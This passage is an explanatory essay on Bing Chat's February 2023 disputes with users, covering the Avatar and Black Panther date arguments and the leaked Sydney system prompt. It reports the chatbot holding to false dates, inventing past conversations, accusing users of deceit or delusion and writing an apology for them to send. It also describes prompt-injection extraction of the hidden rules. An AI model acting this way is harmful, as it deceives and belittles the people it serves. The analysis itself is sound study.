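# Why Bing Chat insisted on false claims and accused users of bad faith

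## What Bing Chat was and how it produced a reply

Bing Chat was the chat mode of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft released it as a limited preview on 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI, which supplied the underlying technology, released its own chatbot, ChatGPT. A user typed a question in ordinary language and got back a few sentences or paragraphs with numbered links to web pages. Within days, users were posting conversations that had gone badly wrong. In one, Bing Chat told a user that the year was 2022, rejected every correction, said the user had "not been a good user" and asked for an apology.

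Chatbots often get facts wrong, and dates are an easy mistake to make. But Bing Chat was part of a search engine, so it is odd that it kept defending the error. The way it produced replies helps explain how this could happen.

### The launch

Microsoft (2023) opened the preview on desktop computers only. Anyone could try sample queries at Bing.com and join a waitlist, and the company planned to let in millions of people over the following weeks. It justified the product by saying that people make 10 billion search queries a day and that, by its estimate, half go unanswered because search engines are good at finding websites but not at handling complicated questions. The new Bing would go through the search results, summarize them and cite "all its sources". In a May post, Microsoft (2023) described the results as "current, cited and conversational".

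Many early users also got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney. A Microsoft spokesperson said the name came from an earlier chat feature, running on older models, that the company began testing in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023).

### The language model

A language model wrote the replies. This is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a text continues. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the standard description. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, it assigns a probability to every possible next one:

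P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred such steps. At each step, the model's only sources of information are the text so far and the numerical settings produced by training.

At the launch, Microsoft said only that the model was a new one from OpenAI, "more powerful than ChatGPT" and customized for search. Microsoft named the model in mid-March, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. It wrote in a statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version" of GPT-4.

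According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 first learned to predict the next token in documents and was then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge the model's replies, and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. In *Bing*, an early blog post about the preview, Willison (2023) wondered whether Microsoft had skipped RLHF for Bing.

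A model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has learned nothing about later events. OpenAI put the end of the vast majority of GPT-4's data at September 2021. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which has no web access and no way to find out the date. If a user asks who the world champions are, the model may well answer France, the 2018 winners, because that is what a well-informed person would have said when its training text was written.

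Bing Chat was supposed to avoid this problem. Before replying, it could search the web and add the results to the text the model read, a technique called retrieval.

### What the model read

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the system last updated that April, lists what the model received when a user sent a message: the message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the metaprompt. "Metaprompt" was Microsoft's name for the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the operator places before the conversation.

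Users soon tricked the chatbot into printing these instructions. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that Microsoft had confirmed to the news site The Verge that the published rules were genuine. The rules in Willison's copy called for a web search whenever the user was seeking information and allowed up to three searches in a turn, meaning one user message and the reply to it. They also required the model to write short suggestions for what the user might say next. Bing showed these as buttons under the reply, which the user could click instead of typing.

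Microsoft's April description gives little detail on how the chatbot chose when to search. *Sydney (Bing Search) Full Prompt Preamble*, a longer copy of the prompt that the user bigeagle posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives more. Nobody has confirmed where this copy came from, but its rules match those in Willison's copy almost word for word. It then gives sample conversations for the model to imitate, which show the steps in order.

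In one sample a user says hello and asks for help. The next line of the text notes that the user is not seeking information, so no search is necessary, and a greeting follows. Then the user asks about a South Korean nuclear fusion experiment that supposedly got hotter than the sun. This time the text goes as follows:

1. A line notes that the user is seeking information and that searches are necessary.
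2. Another line gives a search query.
3. The results appear in the text itself, as a block of titles, web addresses and short extracts.
4. A line states that more information is needed, and a second query asks for the temperature of the sun's core. More results follow.
5. The reply comes next, with numbered references to the results.
6. Last come five suggested questions for the buttons.

If the real system followed this pattern, the model predicted a line of text indicating whether a search was needed, just as it predicted the rest of its output, and the surrounding software acted on that line. If the model wrote "not necessary" when a search was needed, it would have had to answer from its training and the conversation so far.

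### A film question

On 12 February 2023 a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing Chat where *Avatar* was showing that day. The model's input would have contained the instructions, a line giving the time the conversation began (the GitHub copy has one at the start of each sample) and the question. The user was asking for information, so under the rules the model should have written a search query, received results and generated its reply from them, token by token.

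Bing Chat took the question to be about the first *Avatar* film, from 2009. The user began a second turn by explaining that they meant the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The model now had a longer text to continue, which included the opening question, its first reply, the clarification and any new search results. In the second reply, which Willison reproduces, Bing Chat said that the film was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022, a date that had passed eight weeks earlier.

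Bing Chat displayed its search queries while it worked, on lines beginning "Searching for". Willison quotes such lines from another conversation but none from this one, so we can't tell from his account where the false statement came from. It may have come from the model's training, since anything written before September 2021 would have described the sequel as unreleased. An old web page announcing the release date would have had the same effect if it appeared in the search results. Bing Chat may also not have searched at all.

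Whatever its source, the statement was now part of the conversation, and the model would read it again before writing the next reply. Shanahan and colleagues use a guessing game to show how much a reply can depend on the earlier conversation. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. Unless the software gives the model somewhere to write the object down, there is no object, and the model produces each answer to fit the ones already given. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then has the software regenerate the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

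This works well in a guessing game. But if an earlier answer is false, a continuation that fits the conversation so far may well repeat the mistake. The text also includes the user's objections, the search results and the time. How much each of these affects the reply depends on the model's training and on its instructions, which are also part of the text.

The buttons add a small complication. When a user clicks one, words that the model wrote come back to it as the user's message.

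### What a search could not do

Retrieval added text from web pages to the model's input, but the model's reply could still contradict that text. Microsoft called a reply "grounded" if the input sources supported its statements, and acknowledged that Bing could also produce ungrounded replies. Microsoft's early evaluations suggested that ungrounded replies might be more common for some kinds of question, including calculations, financial data and "precise dates of events".

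Microsoft also defined grounding loosely, counting the recent conversation as an input source alongside search results and its own base of fact-checked information. It kept this wording in a later edition of the document, after renaming the product Copilot in Bing. Read literally, the definition allows a false statement in one reply to serve as a source for the next. Once Bing Chat had written that the film was unreleased, a reply repeating the claim could still count as grounded.

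Microsoft also does not describe any step that compared a finished reply with the search results, or with a clock, before the user saw it. Automatic filters checked what users typed and what the model wrote, and could withhold a reply or change the subject. Microsoft said the filters and the system prompt were meant to reduce inaccurate information, among other problems. But it described the filters as detectors of potentially harmful content, so they were not obviously suited to catching a polite sentence with the wrong year in it. The protections it listed against ungrounded statements were mostly aimed at the reader: links to the sources, a notice that the user was dealing with an AI system, and advice to check.

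The closest thing to a check in the GitHub copy is a line in the fusion sample, just before the reply, about making sure that any links come from the search results. That line is also text for the model to imitate, and it covers only links. The sample reply ends with a paragraph on how the fusion community praised the experiment, but the paragraph has no reference and nothing in the results shown mentions such praise. So if the copy is authentic, one of the examples that taught the model how to use search results contained unsupported claims.

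The model was unlikely to make up for the missing check by itself. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it warned that the model could be "confidently wrong" and might not double-check its work where a mistake was likely. It also warned that GPT-4 could be too gullible when a user told it something obviously false, which is the opposite of the fault it showed in the film conversation.

Bing made errors of this sort from the first day. In Microsoft's launch demonstration, it compared the finances of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton later checked the comparison and found that many of the figures were wrong. For example, Bing gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, but the correct number was $2.00.

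*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), a broader audit from Stanford University, tested Bing Chat and three rival services with 1,450 queries in late February and March 2023. Thirty-four people judged the replies against the pages they cited. Citations fully supported 58.7% of Bing Chat's statements about the world. But of the citations it did give, 89.5% supported the sentence they accompanied, the best result of the four services.

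Bing Chat earned that high score partly because it copied or closely paraphrased its sources, whether or not they answered the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated passages about biological evolution. It declined to answer fewer than 0.5% of the queries.

These figures measure whether citations support the sentences, not whether the sentences are true, since an uncited sentence can be correct and a perfectly cited one can repeat an outdated page. Liu and colleagues recorded only the first reply to each query, so their audit includes no cases in which a user told Bing Chat that it was wrong.

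## The argument over Avatar and two others like it

The *Avatar* conversation continued for at least eleven more turns, and by the end Bing Chat was demanding an apology. Curious_Evolver posted screenshots on Reddit under a sarcastic title about the chatbot's customer service. On 13 February a Twitter user, Jon Uleis, shared them with a short summary, and the press then reported the story.

Willison copied out much of the exchange but called his selection "highlights". Two press reports fill gaps near the beginning. Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023) describes a turn that he leaves out. Pringle's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (2023) quotes Bing Chat's reply in that turn and mentions that the user wanted showtimes in the English town of Blackpool. Together the three accounts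 contain thirteen messages from the user, and there may have been more.

### The thirteen turns

| What the user said | What Bing Chat claimed | How it spoke of the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Asked where *Avatar* was showing that day | Took the question to be about the 2009 film | No remark |
| 2. Explained that they meant *The Way of Water* | The film is not out yet and is due on 16 December 2022 | No remark |
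| 3. Asked for today's date | It is 12 February 2023 | No remark |
| 4. Pointed out that the film must then be out | 16 December 2022 "is in the future" | No remark |
| 5. Asked how 2022 could be in the future if this is 2023 | It is 12 February 2022, and the earlier date was a mistake | "You are right", with an apology |
| 6. Said that it is 2023 | It is 2022, as the user's device will confirm | "maybe you are confused or mistaken" |
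| 7. Said that their phone shows 2023 | The phone has a fault, wrong settings or a virus | Hopes the user can fix the phone |
| 8. Said that Bing is new and therefore wrong | Bing has existed since 2009 and has "many reliable sources" | "Please don't doubt me" |
| 9. Said "you are wrong trust me on this one" | It is 2022 | "You are wasting my time and yours" |
| 10. Asked why Bing sounded aggressive | It sounds "assertive", and it is "clearly 2022" | "unreasonable and stubborn" |
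| 11. Offered reasons to believe that it is 2022 | Bing has been "right, clear, and polite" | "You have not been a good user" |
| 12. Said that they had always meant well | Bing has tried to help, inform and entertain | Has shown "only" bad intention and tried to deceive Bing |
| 13. Asked how to help Bing believe them | Nothing can help, and the user must choose from three options | Has "lost my trust and respect" |

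*Who hurt you, AI Bing?* (Waite, 2023) reports that Microsoft soon said the chatbot could become confused in sessions of 15 or more questions. But in the Avatar argument, Bing Chat was wrong about the film by the second turn and about the year by the fifth.

Willison's transcription shows no searches, although in the eighth turn Bing Chat offered to show evidence that it was 2022. Curious_Evolver did not accept the offer, and did not ask for a search in any of the quoted messages. We therefore don't know what effect a search during the argument would have had.

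### Changing the year to keep the film

By the end of the fourth turn, Bing Chat had made three statements:

- The film comes out on 16 December 2022.
- Today is 12 February 2023.
- The film is not out yet.

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. Bing tried to keep them all in its fourth reply, saying, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." That would be right only if you ignored the years and compared the months.

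The user then asked whether 2022 could be in the future "if we are in 2023". Bing Chat agreed that it could not, and concluded that the year must be 2022. The reasoning was logically valid, because the film would already be out in 2023, so if it was still to come, the year could not be 2023. The new date also fitted the rest of the reply, which told the user to wait about ten months.

But the first two statements were true, so Bing Chat should have dropped the third. Instead, it gave up the second and apologized for it. Business Today ran a headline saying that the chatbot "hates admitting its mistakes", but here it readily admitted to a mistake it hadn't made.

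Bing Chat had no trouble finding the correct date. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) noted that it gave the date when the user asked directly. If the GitHub copy of the instructions is authentic, the date was also in a line at the top of the conversation. Repetition also doesn't explain why Bing Chat favored the claim that the film was unreleased. That claim and the correct date had each appeared in two replies by then, so a model that simply followed whichever appeared more often would not have favored the claim.

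Once Bing Chat had changed the year, it had to explain away any evidence that the year was 2023. In the sixth turn, it told the user to check the date on their device, and the user's phone showed 2023. Bing Chat rejected this result and suggested that the phone was malfunctioning, that the user had accidentally changed the time zone or calendar format, or that a virus was interfering with the date.

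When the user next argued that Bing was new, Bing Chat answered that it had been around since 2009. That is true of the search engine, but the chat mode was five days old. Bing Chat also listed its sources as "the web, the news, the calendar, and the time". It may well have had some access to all of these, but it cited nothing from any of them. Its most frequent argument was simply that it was Bing, in phrases such as "I'm Bing, and I know the date".

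### From the date to the user

Up to the eighth turn, Bing Chat attributed the disagreement to confusion or a broken phone. It first complained about the user's conduct in its ninth reply. After the user brought up the chatbot's tone in the tenth turn, the quoted replies were only about which of the two had behaved well, and no longer about the film or the year.

In the eleventh turn of Willison's transcription, the user offered to give reasons "why it is 2022", presumably a typing error for 2023. Taken literally, the user was offering to argue for Bing Chat's own position. Bing Chat refused to listen and said the user had given it no reason to trust them.

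This is only weak evidence that the replies were no longer responding to what the user said about the date. The user also asked Bing Chat to let them "guide" it, which makes it fairly clear that they still disagreed, and a person in a quarrel might overlook the typing error too. The reply is equally consistent with a model that had lost track of the year and one that had understood what the user meant.

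In its last reply, Bing Chat gave the user three options: admit that they were wrong and apologize, stop arguing and let it help with something else, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Otherwise, it said, it would have to end the conversation itself. Buttons for the first two options appeared under the reply. Clicking one sent its text as the user's next message, and the apology Bing Chat had written for the user read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior".

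Curious_Evolver seems to have taken it fairly well. Vice's *Users Report Microsoft’s ‘Unhinged’ Bing AI Is Lying, Berating Them* quotes their comment, "Not a nice experience tbh", after which they added that it was funny too.

### Black Panther

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware attack, saw the Reddit post and tried the same thing with another film. He asked whether *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, which had been released on 11 November 2022, was out. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* gives the fullest account of what followed.

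Bing Chat said that the film was not out yet. Hutchins objected that it was already 2023. "No, it's not", Bing Chat replied, giving the date as 14 February 2022 and telling him that he was a year ahead of himself. After more argument, Hutchins accused the chatbot of gaslighting him, that is, of trying to make him doubt his own sanity. Bing Chat denied it and said that he was the one who was "confused or delusional", and that denying the date was "a sign of delusion".

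In the quoted part of this conversation, Bing Chat never gives the correct year, so it has nothing to retract. Otherwise, it follows the same order as in the first conversation. It makes a false statement about a film, then gives a false year that would make the statement true, then judges the person who objected.

The false dates suggest that Bing Chat may have had access to the current date. On 12 February 2023 it said that it was 12 February 2022. With Hutchins it said 14 February 2022. The day and month were probably right again, or nearly right, because 14 February was the day after Uleis's tweet. A program with no access to the date would have needed luck to get them right, and a model relying only on its training data might have been expected to say 2021.

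The simplest explanation is that Bing Chat had the real date available and changed only the year, by the smallest amount that would leave the film unreleased. The *Avatar* conversation shows this happening, but for Hutchins's conversation it is a guess. Web pages from 2022 announcing the film could have led the model to the same year.

### A high school

Harry McCracken, global technology editor of the magazine Fast Company, argued with Bing Chat about the history of his own high school. According to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s new Bing AI chatbot is already insulting and gaslighting users*, Bing Chat was wrong and would not admit it. It told him that he was making himself look "foolish and stubborn", and that it did not want to waste more time on a "pointless and frustrating argument".

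Waite also reports the argument and includes a tweet that McCracken posted on 14 February. Neither writer says which fact was in dispute, so readers can't check who was right. McCracken presumably knew his school well, but he may have misremembered. This case is much weaker evidence of a false claim than the two about films, which anyone could check with a calendar.

A fault in how Bing Chat handled dates might explain the film disputes. For example, the software could have passed the time to the model in a confusing format. But that kind of fault would not make it call someone foolish over the history of a school, so at least part of the explanation has to cover how Bing Chat responded to disagreement in general.

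### Other disputes over facts

A user called Adam Desrosiers argued with Bing Chat about his own past. *AI #1*, thezvi's roundup of that week's events, takes the case from a collection on the forum LessWrong. Bing Chat told Desrosiers that it always remembered him. When he challenged this, it produced summaries of supposed conversations with him at Halloween, on Veterans Day and at Christmas, all before he could have used it. He pointed this out, and Bing Chat replied that he was mistaken. It also claimed to know a story of his better than he did. "You don't know the story you wrote", it told him, and asked whether he could prove otherwise.

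A web search could not have settled that argument, because the conversations did not exist and Desrosiers himself was the best authority on them. In another conversation from the same collection, Bing Chat attributed to a user a statement about having no friends and no purpose in life. The user had never typed it, and the evidence was in the conversation that formed the model's input, but Bing Chat would not back down.

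Bing Chat could be just as rude when it was right. On 15 February a Reddit user reported telling it, as a test, that someone called Gertrude von Splonk was the king of Spain. The reply, which Waite quotes, began reasonably with "I'm sorry, but I don't think you are right". In the twelve short sentences that followed, it called the user "wrong" and "confused" at the start and "stupid" and "crazy" by the end.

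So Bing Chat could insult users even when it had no error to defend, as in the von Splonk reply. The false claim and the abuse appear together in the *Avatar* conversation, but they may have had partly separate causes, one that made Bing Chat hold on to a claim and another that made it turn on anyone who disagreed.

Business Today reports that when another user tested Bing Chat for the *Avatar* error, it correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 and told the user they had "time-travelled". The user then remarked that it had told someone else otherwise and was now admitting its mistake. Bing Chat denied admitting anything and said, "I was right all along". It added that the user was the one who had thought it was 2022 and needed to update their calendar.

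This reply is strange because Bing Chat had changed its position on the year but kept the same attitude. It now defended the correct date by inventing a mistake and attributing it to the user. It had no access to the other person's conversation, so it could not have known whether there was anything to admit.

Bing Chat did sometimes back down. GeekWire, a technology news site, published reporter Todd Bishop's account of arguing with it over his own earlier reporting on Porch Group's growth plans. Bing Chat had given the wrong target date for the company's plan to double its value. It acknowledged the mistake and told Bishop, "I hope you can forgive me". Business Today describes a later screenshot, posted by Uleis, in which Bing Chat apologized for the confusion over *Avatar*. Uleis took this to mean that the error had been fixed.

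Bishop and McCracken were both journalists, each disputing a fact he knew at first hand, but one got an apology and the other got insults. The published accounts don't include enough of either conversation to explain the difference.

Bing Chat also turned hostile when users brought up its leaked rules or unflattering press coverage. Those disputes were of a different kind because they were about Bing Chat itself.

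### Whether the screenshots are real

Chat screenshots are easy to fake, and several outlets said at the time that they could not vouch for these. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* called the *Avatar* exchange "alleged". It quoted the best-known line as "You have been a bad user", which differs from Willison's transcription. Business Today warned that the whole post might be fake. Vice had no access to Bing Chat.

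Willison first thought the conversation looked like a prank. He decided it probably wasn't, because it resembled the other strange conversations that were appearing and Curious_Evolver's comment history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's. Neither reason is strong alone, since a good forgery would also resemble those conversations and a prankster can have an ordinary comment history.

Hutchins's conversation is better evidence because he was a public figure with a reputation to lose, and Bing Chat gave him the same false year when he asked about a different film. If the *Avatar* screenshots were fake, either Hutchins faked his too or Bing Chat happened to behave just as the forger had imagined. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reported that screen recordings existed of some conversations and that its own staff had recorded similar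 ones. It concluded that many of the reports were probably true, but that nobody could confirm all of them.

An older complaint supports the same conclusion. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) links to a Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT. In it, a user in India complained that a rude new chat mode in Bing had told them, "You are either ignorant or stubborn". Bing Chat later called Curious_Evolver "unreasonable and stubborn" and McCracken "foolish and stubborn". A hoaxer in February could have copied the style from other screenshots then circulating, but the November complaint predates them all.

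Microsoft didn't call the screenshots fake when it had the chance. Pringle reports that a spokesperson, after seeing the replies, said only that the company expected mistakes during the preview and wanted feedback. That statement was generic, but Microsoft went further in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, and acknowledged that the model could answer in "a style we didn’t intend".

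Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the viral stories by entering the same prompts, but said that this never seemed to work. He suspected that Bing Chat was learning or that Microsoft was updating it. Another possible explanation is that every reply is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different conversations. Thompson later used a different approach and got Bing Chat to call him a bad researcher and a bad person.

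The combined evidence makes it very likely that Bing Chat insisted on the wrong year and insulted people who corrected it. The evidence for its exact wording is weaker. An argument that depends on a single phrase, such as the slip in the eleventh turn, relies on one user's screenshots and one blogger's transcription of them.

### How often it happened

Even if they are all real, the screenshots don't show how common the behavior was. People post conversations that are funny or alarming, and journalists choose the best of those. Newspapers would not have reported a chat in which Bing Chat said "sorry, you're right" and gave the showtimes. Bishop's apology reached print because he was a reporter writing about the argument.

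Some users were also trying to provoke Bing Chat. The Washington Post suggested that this might be true of many who posted its hostile replies, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who said, "It's human nature to try to break these things". Hutchins and the von Splonk user were both running tests. Curious_Evolver seems to have started with an ordinary question about showtimes, so the behavior did not require a user who set out to provoke it, but they did keep arguing for longer than most people would have.

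Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) says that "many other users" found that Bing Chat argued with people who told it the year was 2023. This suggests there were more cases than the two famous ones, but the article gives no number.

The figures Microsoft released don't help much either, because they measure how long conversations were, not how many contained a disagreement. Microsoft told The Washington Post that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages and that thousands of people had used the new Bing. According to The Decoder, it also said that most users stopped before five messages and that about one percent had conversations of more than 50.

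Calculating how often Bing Chat held on to a false claim would require collecting all the conversations in which a user told it that it was wrong and checking who was right. Microsoft may have had the records to do this, but it has not published such a count. From the published cases alone, the share could be one in three or one in a thousand. Bishop's case shows that it was below 100 percent, and Thompson's failed attempts suggest that, at least by the middle of the month, the *Avatar* prompts did not reliably trigger this behavior.

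This limits what we can learn about the cause from the transcripts. They show that the system could produce this behavior, but not how often it did. If it happened in one dispute in a thousand, the explanation might be an unlucky run of random choices early in a conversation. If it happened in one in three, something in the training or the instructions must have been pushing the model toward it most of the time.

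### Whether it was gaslighting

Uleis, Willison and much of the press called Bing Chat's behavior gaslighting. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is going mad. In everyday use it often just means confidently denying something obvious. Bing Chat's behavior fits that looser definition, but so does the behavior of anyone who is stubbornly wrong about an obvious fact.

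The philosopher Kate Abramson gave a stricter account in her 2014 paper *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*. She describes gaslighting as a form of emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that their perceptions, memories or beliefs are groundless, typically so groundless that the person would have to be crazy to hold them.

Much of what Bing Chat wrote fits this description closely. It told Hutchins that his belief about the date was a sign of delusion, and told Curious_Evolver that their phone was broken and that they were not making any sense. The reply to Desrosiers may be the nearest match, because it attacked his memory of his own writing, which he could not check against a phone or calendar.

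The difficulty is the word "tries". Abramson doesn't require a conscious plan, so objecting that a chatbot has none isn't enough. But there must be some aim, and the transcripts don't reveal one. The model was producing likely continuations of a text, and people fairly often write quarrels in which one side calls the other deluded. Something inside the model may have worked like an aim to wear the user down, or the model may only have been continuing the quarrel, and the words on the screen would be the same in either case.

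Bing Chat told Hutchins, "I'm not gaslighting you", but this is little evidence of its intent, because the same process produced both the denial and the false date. A confession would have been equally weak evidence.

Some philosophers define gaslighting more broadly. Rachel McKinnon's 2017 chapter *Allies Behaving Badly* describes a subtler, often unintentional kind, in which a listener doubts that someone is a reliable witness to what they report. Bing Chat's replies fit that description even if we assume nothing about its aims. When Curious_Evolver reported what their phone showed, it questioned the phone and later the user's honesty. However, McKinnon was writing about people, and about listeners whose doubts the speaker takes seriously.

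It is not clear that Bing Chat's doubts persuaded anyone. Nobody in these accounts began to doubt what year it was. Hutchins accused Bing Chat of gaslighting, and Curious_Evolver found the exchange unpleasant and funny. A user who was less sure of the facts, for instance about a company's finances or a school's history, might have given in. But that user would have had no reason to post a screenshot, because they would have thought Bing Chat had corrected their mistake.

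## What the chatbot's instructions said about dates and disagreement

Every reply to Curious_Evolver continued a text that began with Microsoft's instructions. The copies of those instructions that users published in February 2023 contain no order to stand by earlier answers, which would have explained most of the *Avatar* argument. The copies do contain rules on searching, reasoning and manipulative users, and some of that language appeared in the argument.

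### The February rules

The copy that Willison reproduces has about 40 short rules, which call the chatbot Sydney. These matter most for the disputes:

- Sydney's own knowledge was current only until "some point in the year of 2021" and could be inaccurate. Web searches would help bring it up to date.
- Sydney should "always" search when a user was seeking information or when results might help, whatever it already knew.
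- Sydney should never search for the same query twice, unless the earlier results had expired.
- Sydney's reasoning should be "rigorous, intelligent and defensible".
- Sydney's responses should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".
- If a user set up a situation to "manipulate Sydney", for example by testing it or acting, Sydney should respond in one of three ways. It could do the task with a short disclaimer if the result was harmless, summarize search results neutrally, or do a similar but harmless task.

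The rules on knowledge and searching should have helped Curious_Evolver, because a model that followed them would have looked up the film again. But "no today is 2023" is a statement rather than a question. In the fusion sample, the search came after a line noting that the user was seeking information, while a user who says an answer is wrong is offering information. The broader wording, about results that might help, would cover an objection, but the model still had to predict whether searching would help.

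The ban on repeated queries may have made things worse. If Bing Chat searched for the film's release date in the second turn, this rule discouraged it from repeating that search once the user disputed the answer. But it could still have reworded the search, and the rules don't define when results expire.

Another rule limited replies to facts from the search results whenever those results did not fully answer the user. If the search had returned an old page announcing the *Avatar* sequel for 16 December 2022, the model could have followed the rule by repeating the page. Determining that the date had passed required comparing it with the current date, which was not a search result. The rules warned that results might be "incomplete or irrelevant", but not that a page might be old.

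A defensible position is one that holds up when challenged, so the word "defensible" in the instructions was not an order to defend every claim. The claim that it was 2022 did not hold up, because a user's phone showed a different date. The model may still have associated the word with arguing, but there is no evidence either way about the word's effect.

Willison suggested, half joking, that the line requiring entertaining and engaging replies might explain the chatbot's weirdness. That doesn't explain the quarrel well, because the same line also required "positive" replies and another rule prohibited Sydney from being "controversial".

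### Traces of the rules in the argument

The instructions explain some of Bing Chat's wording better than they explain its stubbornness. Under the rules, replies should be informative, entertaining and engaging. In its eleventh reply Bing Chat called itself "helpful, informative, and engaging", and in its twelfth it said it had tried to "inform" and "entertain" the user. These are ordinary words for praising a chatbot, but the use of all three within two replies suggests that the model was describing itself in the language of its instructions.

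The rules also required Sydney to identify as "Bing Search" and not as an assistant. This probably explains why, when the user rightly objected that Bing Chat was new, it dismissed the objection by citing the age of the search engine.

The apology button has a similar explanation. The rules allowed the model to draw on its own earlier responses when it wrote the suggested messages, and it had just demanded an apology.

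The effect of the rule about manipulation is harder to assess. The rule introduced the idea of a user who tries to manipulate the chatbot, and Bing Chat accused Curious_Evolver of trying to deceive and confuse it. But the rule prescribed only mild responses, and one of them, summarizing search results, might well have settled the dispute about the date.

Marvin von Hagen, the student whose copy Willison reproduces, got a reply that followed the rule much more closely than anything in the *Avatar* transcript. After he had published the instructions, he asked Bing Chat for its opinion of him. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and then listed the three responses almost word for word. But the wording may not have come from its own instructions, because Bing Chat had just searched the web for von Hagen and for itself, and may have found the rules there.

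### What the rules left out

No rule in the February copies of the instructions covers a user who says an answer is wrong. The model had no instruction to check again, ask what the user had seen, concede or stand firm. Microsoft added rules about disagreement only after the arguments had become news. Until then, the closest guidance for dealing with a user who kept objecting was the rule about manipulation, which concerned people with bad motives.

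The copies also have no rule for resolving a conflict between the date in the text and what the model would expect from its training, such as a rule that the supplied date is final. The line about 2021 was a warning that the model's facts might be old, but it did not state that events the model had learned to describe as future might therefore have already happened.

Microsoft later said that, in the model's input, the conversation gave context to the request, the system prompt aligned the reply with the company's principles and users' expectations, and the search results supplied the facts. This description does not mention the date. So if an old web page, the model's training and the clock conflicted, the published instructions did not specify which the model should rely on. Researchers have since studied such conflicts in other models.

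### Whether the copies are genuine

The instructions reached the public through the chatbot itself, which could have invented them, since language models can produce convincing fake documents. The main reason to trust them is that different people got nearly the same text. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), Stanford student Kevin Liu obtained the rules the day after the launch, and von Hagen independently got the same list a day later. Coxxs (2023), a GitHub user, posted another copy on 13 February, the day after the *Avatar* argument.

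The Coxxs copy differs from von Hagen's mainly in its rules on advertising. Von Hagen's has one rule, which allows the model to write a query for advertisements. The Coxxs copy has two, which set out when the model must write such a query and when it must not. Von Hagen's copy, as Willison prints it, also has a few garbled characters where the Coxxs copy has the names of Chinese and Japanese written in those languages. That looks like a mistake in converting a screenshot to text.

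The chatbot is unlikely to have made up the rules on the spot, because it gave several people the same 40 or so. Someone could have copied an earlier version, or the chatbot could have found one online, but then the advertising rules should have matched too. Small changes from day to day also fit the account of Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, who confirmed the rules to The Verge and called them "part of an evolving list of controls".

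Microsoft's documents offer a little more support. In April, the company gave "communicate in the user's language of choice" as an example of a line that its system prompt might include. The February copies have a rule with almost the same wording.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who ran Bing, seemed to contradict Roulston. He tweeted that "the real prompt would have some few-shots", meaning sample exchanges for the model to imitate. The copies then in circulation had none, so some readers concluded the leaks were fake. Skeptics also pointed out that the chatbot had told users about update and delete commands that it had probably made up.

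The two Microsoft statements can both be true if the published rules were real but incomplete. The last of the February rules refers to the rules as "anything above this line", which suggests that more text came below. The invented commands do not appear in the von Hagen or Coxxs copies.

A rule that appears in several copies of the prompt was very likely in the original, but a rule missing from the copies could have been in a part that nobody extracted. The original probably did lack rules about disagreement, though, since Microsoft would have had less reason to add rules on the subject if it already had some.

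### The longer copy

The copy that bigeagle posted includes the kind of sample Parakhin mentioned, the conversation about nuclear fusion in which the user is called Human A. A line above the conversation gives the time as 16:13:49 on Sunday 30 October 2022.

The next conversation is with a second user, Human B, and began on Monday 19 December 2022. Human B asks where to find a farm supply store in Ottawa, Illinois. Search results follow, but there is no reply. The text ends with an instruction to write Sydney's next response.

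So Human B in the second conversation was apparently a user waiting for an answer, rather than part of a finished example, and 19 December was the day they asked. A report from an early user of the preview supports this reading. When they asked Bing Chat to summarize its conversation with Human B, it summarized its conversation with them.

If that is right, this version was in use in December 2022, about seven weeks before the public launch. Its rules also look like an earlier draft. They describe Sydney as the "conversation mode" of Bing, where the February copies have "chat mode", and they don't mention advertising. One of the two lines in the safety section required Sydney to "disengage gracefully" when it detected adversarial behavior. Bing Chat's threat to end the *Avatar* conversation sounds a little like this, though it was not graceful. But that line is missing from both February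 copies, so it may no longer have applied.

The origin of this copy is unclear. Human B asks only about the store, never about the instructions, so they do not seem to be the person who extracted the text.

For the dispute on 12 February, what matters is whether the October sample was still in the prompt. Several clues suggest that it was:

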